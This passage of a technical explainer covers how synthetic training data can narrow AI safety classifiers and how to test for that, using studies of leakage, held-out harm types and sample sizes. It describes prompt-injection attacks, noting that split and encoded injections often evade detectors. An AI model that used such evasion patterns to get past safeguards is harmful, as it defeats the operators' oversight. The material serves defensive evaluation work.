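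Changing a classifier's design can also sometimes make up for a gap in its training data. One of Google's probes, trained only on short prompts, missed 87.9% of harmful requests in very long prompts. Adding long prompts to the training data cut this to 1.3% but made training 22 times as expensive. Another probe, which uses the highest score from any short stretch of text instead of averaging over the whole prompt, missed only 3.0% without being trained on any long prompts. The first probe had probably learned to recognize harmful requests, but averaging over hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens weakened the signal.

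### Finding the kinds of harm that are missing

Builders with access to traffic can use it to decide which examples to label or generate. In active learning, the current classifier helps choose the cases that people label next. *Constitutional Classifiers* credits a paper by Markov and colleagues at OpenAI, first released in 2022, with identifying the role of active learning and data quality in training moderation systems. Markov and colleagues also used synthetic data.

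Active learning saves a lot of labelling when harm is rare. In the earlier example, people who labelled random exchanges would find one harmful case in 10,000, compared with one in 12 if they labelled only what the classifier flagged. But people who labelled only flagged exchanges would never see the 10 harmful ones that the classifier scored like ordinary traffic. Retraining on the flagged cases would add more examples of the kinds of harm the classifier already detects, so this form of active learning can also narrow the data.

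Sangfor looks for unfamiliar conversations as well. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe a system that represents each conversation by an embedding and gives it a novelty score, the average cosine distance to its 10 nearest training examples:

s(x) = (1/10) Σ (1 − cos(x, x′)).

The system scores each training example against the others, then keeps conversations that score higher than 99% of those examples. It groups similar conversations and sends a group to human reviewers once it has at least 30 members. A harmful conversation can therefore reach reviewers even if the classifier labels it safe.

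The minimum of 30 keeps isolated cases from reaching reviewers, but it also delays the discovery of rare harm. If the missed subtype appears 10 times in a million exchanges, the system must process three million exchanges before the group reaches 30, even if it notices every case and groups them correctly. In practice, customers report most of the new categories.

When reviewers confirm a new kind of harm, Sangfor's system takes a description and at least 30 examples, then has three language models from different developers write about 4,000 texts. Half of the texts are harmless, and for a new category, all the harmless texts are on the same topic as the harmful ones. For example, the harmful texts about gambling help people bet, while the harmless ones discourage it. Anthropic found such close pairs noisy, but Sangfor's system writes instructions for judging each category and uses them to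 check the labels.

Ming and colleagues tested successive versions of the classifier on real traffic, plus a few harmless cases that staff added. The table shows F1, in percent, for three new categories. The middle column gives the score for the version just before each category's update.

| New category | Original classifier | After updates for other threats | After its own update |
|---|---|---|---|
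| Misinformation about territorial sovereignty | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Misinformation about physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |

The original classifier had about 200,000 training examples, and each update added between 2,000 and 2,800. Thousands of generated examples of other threats did little to improve the classifier's performance on gambling. The gambling update raised recall from the original classifier's 43% to 99% and cut the false positive rate from 18% to 1.5%. Synthetic examples written from a few dozen real ones were evidently varied enough for the classifier to recognise real cases of the same kind.

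These three categories had no independent test set. The test cases came from the same company's traffic as the examples that guided the generators, so they may resemble those examples more than future cases will. The method also depends on the generators' abilities. Over two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats, and the one it failed on involved a language that the generators wrote poorly.

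Sangfor also discards many of the generated texts. It runs the current classifier on each text eight times and keeps every text that the classifier gets wrong or is unsure about in any run, along with some of the easy ones. For gambling, training on the 2,740 selected texts gave an F1 of 98.6%, compared with 97.3% for all 4,000. Keeping only the difficult texts lowered F1 to 90.1% and raised the false positive rate to 8.8%. The classifier still needed typical examples, so keeping only unusual cases to make the training data more varied could make the classifier worse.

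## How to test whether synthetic examples have narrowed a safety classifier

A safety classifier has narrowed if it catches most synthetic harmful examples but a clearly smaller share of real ones or of unfamiliar kinds of harm. Suppose real harm comes in five equally common kinds, and the language model that generates the training examples covers only three of them. The classifier catches 95% of those three kinds and 20% of the other two. If the same language model generates the test examples, they will cover the same three kinds, and measured recall will be 95%. Recall on real harm will be 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 20% = 65%. A larger synthetic test set would make the 95% estimate more precise, but it would still omit the other two kinds.

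Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, found such a gap. The classifier was trained on synthetic prompts, about half of them prompt injections, which are written to make a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. It scored 100% accuracy in every run on a random tenth of the training pool. A classifier trained in the same way caught only 22.2% of 60 injections written by people. Two published classifiers also missed most of these injections, catching 42% and 37%. A third, trained on other examples from the same human-written dataset, caught 98%.

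### Oversampling before splitting the data

Test results can also be inflated if the builder oversamples the data before splitting them into training and test sets. Suppose a builder has 40 real harmful examples, adds 360 with SMOTE, and puts a random fifth of all the data in the test set. SMOTE has used each real example as the starting point for 9 synthetic ones and, on average, as the neighbor for 9 more. For a real example in the test set, about 14 of those 18 are in the training set. About 90% of the harmful test cases are themselves synthetic, and most of them lie on a line between two real examples, at least one of which is in the training set. The classifier can therefore score well just by memorizing the positions of the training points.

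Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020), in *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, measured this leak on data with no pattern to learn. They generated 10,000 random points with five features and labelled a random tenth positive. AUROC was 0.48, no better than guessing, when they split the data before applying SMOTE, but 0.95 when they applied SMOTE before splitting.

They had noticed near-perfect results in premature birth studies that used a public database of electrical recordings from the wombs of 300 pregnant women, 38 of whom gave birth early. They reimplemented 11 studies that they suspected of oversampling before splitting. Seven of these had reported AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.99. The reimplementations came close to the published results only when they oversampled before splitting. Without that mistake, the same seven methods scored between 0.47 and 0.62. Adetunji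 (2026), in *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction*, kept each patient's data on one side of the split and got 0.51 for recordings up to the 26th week and 0.47 for later ones.

Without the leak, oversampling had a much smaller effect. When Vandewiele and colleagues applied it correctly, it raised AUROC by 0.02 to 0.11 in all 11 reimplementations. The data included only 38 early births, so the smaller gains could easily be due to chance.

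Oversampling before splitting the data is a common mistake. Intharah and colleagues read the full text of 110 studies that applied SMOTE and found that 46 had resampled the whole dataset before splitting it, while another 23 did not report the order. They also found eight studies that compared the two orders, and oversampling first inflated the results in all eight.

In 46 of the 110 applications, the researchers scored their classifier on resampled test data, which distorts precision even without leakage. The classifier with 8% precision in the example of a million exchanges would have 99.9% precision on a balanced test set.

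Readers can sometimes tell from published scores alone that data was mistakenly oversampled before the split. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) explains that this increases the number of test cases, so the reported scores may be impossible for the original data. For example, a classifier tested once on each of 38 early births can have a recall of 94.7% (36 caught) or 97.4% (37 caught), but not 96%.

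### Splitting by seed

Paraphrasing can cause the same leak in text. If a language model rewrites each real example ten times and the builder puts a random tenth of all the texts into the test set, almost every test text has another version of the same example in the training data. With one rewrite per example, 90% do. Templates have a similar effect. In Akhi's random split, 70.1% of the test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt.

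The builder should split the data by seed, dividing the real examples first and then making synthetic training examples only from the training part. This keeps a real example and everything derived from it on the same side of the split. SMOTE must look for neighbours only among the training examples. Examples shown to a language model as a guide, or used to calculate a steering vector, must also come from the training part. If the language model worked from templates or character descriptions instead of real examples, the builder should split by template or description.

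Adetunji recommends resampling medical signals by the unit the results should generalise to. For a safety classifier, that could be a conversation, a user or an attack technique. If one attacker wrote 50 of the harmful conversations, splitting by conversation tests whether the classifier recognises more of that attacker's work, while splitting by user tests whether it recognises other attackers.

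A careful split doesn't always lower the results. In a stricter test, Akhi used documents, attack sentences and harmless instructions that were not in the training data. The classifier still caught every attack of the two familiar types in the test and missed only attacks of types that were absent from the training data.

### A comparison that isolates sameness

Real harm may simply be harder to recognise than synthetic harm, so a gap in recall doesn't prove that the synthetic examples did any damage. To find out, a builder can train the same classifier in five ways:

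- on the real examples only
- on the real examples, with class weights
- on the real examples plus copies of the harmful ones
- on the real examples plus interpolated harmful ones
- on the real examples plus harmful ones written by a language model

Comparing a classifier trained on copies with one trained on interpolated examples shows the effect of the synthetic points, provided both training sets have the same number of harmful examples.

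The builder should train all five classifiers for the same number of steps and test them on the same set of real cases. Because oversampling raises scores, the builder should set each classifier's threshold separately, so that all five flag the same share of real harmless exchanges, say 0.1%.

A sample of 100,000 ordinary exchanges is enough to set this threshold fairly well, because the 100 false alarms it allows have a margin of error of about 20. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, the sample will contain about ten harmful ones, so someone should read every flagged exchange before counting it as a false alarm.

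Testers should also try the same number of settings for each method and choose among them using validation data. Intharah and colleagues found that 35 of 71 studies had chosen settings using their final evaluation data. One study tried 294 configurations of its own variant but only 2 of SMOTE. Testers should also repeat training with different random seeds. When Akhi did this with the two smaller versions of DeBERTa-v3, accuracy had a standard deviation of more than 10 percentage points.

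A builder with spare real examples can add a sixth training set whose extra examples are also real. In *Beyond Realism*, Simionescu and Costa (2026) divide the improvement from adding generated examples by the improvement from adding the same number of real ones. If generated examples raised a score from 60% to 66% and real ones raised it from 60% to 80%, the ratio would be 0.3. They count negative ratios as 0, so a builder should also check the change in score from adding generated examples to see whether they made the classifier worse.

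### Withholding one kind of harm at a time

A real test set contains only kinds of harm that someone has already found. To estimate how a classifier would handle an unfamiliar kind, the builder can remove every example of one known kind from the training data, retrain the classifier and measure its recall on real cases of that kind. The builder must also remove synthetic examples made from the withheld cases and any examples of that kind that a language model wrote without being asked for them. The builder then repeats the test for each other kind.

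Akhi withheld several types of attack from the training data at once. The classifier caught 88.1% of attacks that split an instruction into pieces, but only 18.2% of those that disguised it, for example by writing it backwards or in code. Adding 24 examples of these two types to the training data raised accuracy from 66.7% to 96.5% on a test of the remaining examples and harmless prompts. The total amount of training data mattered much less: with the types still withheld, accuracy on the full test was 76.2% using a quarter of the data and 75.5% using all of it.

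However, the 24 examples also made the classifier flag harmless text in the same form. On new prompts with unfamiliar kinds of encoding, recall rose from 23.3% to 96.0%, but the share of harmless encoded prompts it flagged rose from 8.0% to 90.7%. The training data contained no harmless encoded prompts. A test on a withheld kind of harmful case therefore also needs harmless cases that look similar.

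Builders can also withhold a whole data source from training and test the classifier on it. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained linear probes using 18 datasets of harmful and harmless prompts. AUROC was 0.996 when the training and test data came from the same datasets, and 0.912 when the tested dataset was excluded from training. Another classifier identified a prompt's source dataset 96.6% of the time. Because 11 of the datasets were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, a prompt's source was often enough to determine its label.

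Fomin pooled scores from separately trained probes, one for each withheld dataset. These scores may not have been on the same scale, which may account for some of the drop in AUROC. The test is still useful to builders who combine data from several generators or vendors, because withholding a generator also tests whether the classifier depends on that generator's style. That style stays in the training data when only a kind of harm is withheld.

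### Reading the results: an invented example

Suppose a builder has 400 real harmful conversations, 80 of each of five kinds. The builder puts 20 of each kind in the training data and the other 60 in the test set. The last three training sets in the table each add 900 harmful examples. The table shows invented figures for recall at a false positive rate of 0.1%. For the last column, the builder retrains each classifier five times, leaving a different kind out of the training data each time, and tests it on the 60 real cases of the omitted kind.

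| Training data (invented results) | New synthetic harm | Real harm | Real harm of a withheld kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | not tested | 62% | 35% |
| Class weights | not tested | 66% | 36% |
| Copies | not tested | 66% | 35% |
| Interpolated | 97% | 63% | 27% |
| Generated | 95% | 74% | 48% |

Class weights and copies both raised recall on real harm by 4 points, so giving the harmful class more weight probably helped. Interpolated examples gave that class as much weight as copies did, but recall was 3 points lower than with copies on real harm and 8 points lower on withheld kinds. The 3-point gap is only 9 of the 300 test cases and could be chance, but the 8-point gap is 24 cases and is harder to dismiss. A builder who compared interpolation only with the untreated data would see a gain of 1 point on real harm and might conclude that interpolation was harmless.

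Too little variation among the synthetic examples is a likely reason for the lost recall, but some interpolated points may also have the wrong label. To separate these explanations, the builder could let the interpolation weight u range from 0 to 1.5, which restores the variance. If recall recovered, reduced variation would be the more likely cause.

The classifier trained on generated examples has also narrowed, since its recall is 21 points lower on real harm than on synthetic harm. It is still the best of the five on both real harm and withheld kinds of harm, so the builder should keep the generated examples and look for the kinds they lack.

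### Checking the examples directly

With three random seeds, the comparison above takes 90 training runs. This is easy for a linear probe but takes a lot of compute for a large language model, so builders may want to check the synthetic examples before training on them.

One check measures the distance from each synthetic example to the nearest real one. Privacy researchers use it to look for copied records, comparing the smallest distances with those for real records that the generator never saw. In *The DCR Delusion*, Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) ran nine experiments with older types of generator, and in seven of them every synthetic dataset passed. But attackers could often infer whether particular records had been in the training data, with an AUROC above 0.8 for some records. Yao and colleagues conclude that the check detects only the worst leaks, such as a dataset made up mostly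 of copies.

The check also doesn't reliably measure variety, because a thousand versions of one new phishing email could all be far from every real example. It is more useful to measure in the other direction, from each real test case to the nearest synthetic example. A large distance may point to a missing kind of harm, though it could also mean only that the real case is longer or has a different style.

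Closeness to real data can be misleading too. Simionescu and Costa used each example's nearest neighbours to measure how thoroughly real and generated examples mixed. As they replaced more of the generated examples with copies of training data, the mixing score rose, but adding the examples to the training data helped less.

Another check is to measure the variety of the whole set, for instance by how much it compresses. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) reports that such scores depend on length. News articles averaging 452 words shrank by a factor of 2.6, compared with 2.3 for human-written summaries averaging 52 words, so the articles looked more repetitive. The paper recommends reporting length alongside the score and suggests cutting texts to equal length as one way to make scores comparable. Deshpande and colleagues shortened texts for this reason when they measured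 the loss of variety from steering. A score based on embeddings hardly differed between human-written and model-written text.

Variety can also increase for bad reasons. If a tenth of the "harmful" texts were really recipes, the set would look more varied. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested six measures of realism and six of coverage on artificial data for which they knew the right answer, and found that every measure failed many of the tests. In one test, they removed up to nine of ten clusters from the synthetic data. They also expected measures to give stable results with 1,000 examples, which is more than many builders have for a rare kind of harm.

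A third option is to train a classifier, called a discriminator, to tell real harmful examples from synthetic ones. If it fails, the two sets may still differ. The discriminator may be too weak, like the random forest that could not identify SMOTE points in experiments by Ganev and colleagues, or there may be too little data. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark of invented citations, reports no significant differences between real and synthetic cases in title length, number of authors or year for six of nine types, but notes that this could reflect a lack of data rather than similarity.

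Even if a discriminator can tell synthetic examples from real ones, the safety classifier may not use the same clues. *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (2026) reports that a classifier found signs of synthetic origin in training data for language models, but that models trained on the data didn't measurably rely on those signs. *Synthetic Artifact Auditing* (2025) proposes examining the trained classifier instead, and hypothesizes that training on synthetic text makes it more confident about synthetic inputs than real ones. A builder could have the generator rewrite real harmless texts in its own style. If their meaning stayed the same but their harm scores rose, the classifier would probably be relying on style.

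### How many real cases a test needs

Suppose a classifier misses 1% of real harm. The chance that it catches all of n independent cases is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% when n reaches 299. A builder therefore needs about 300 real harmful cases, with no misses, to conclude with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%. The number rises quickly if the classifier misses even one:

| Miss rate to rule out | Cases needed with no misses | Cases needed with one miss |
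|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

The test cases must be independent, so 300 paraphrases of 30 conversations are not enough. They must also represent the harm the builder cares about. To rule out a 1% miss rate separately for each of 20 kinds of harm, the builder would need about 6,000 cases. Even a perfect result on a very small group is weak evidence. One published classifier in Akhi's comparison caught all eight attacks in languages other than English, which is compatible with a miss rate of up to 31%.

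If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, reviewers would have to read about three million random exchanges to find 300 harmful ones. They can't measure how many harmful exchanges the classifier misses by reading only the ones it flags.
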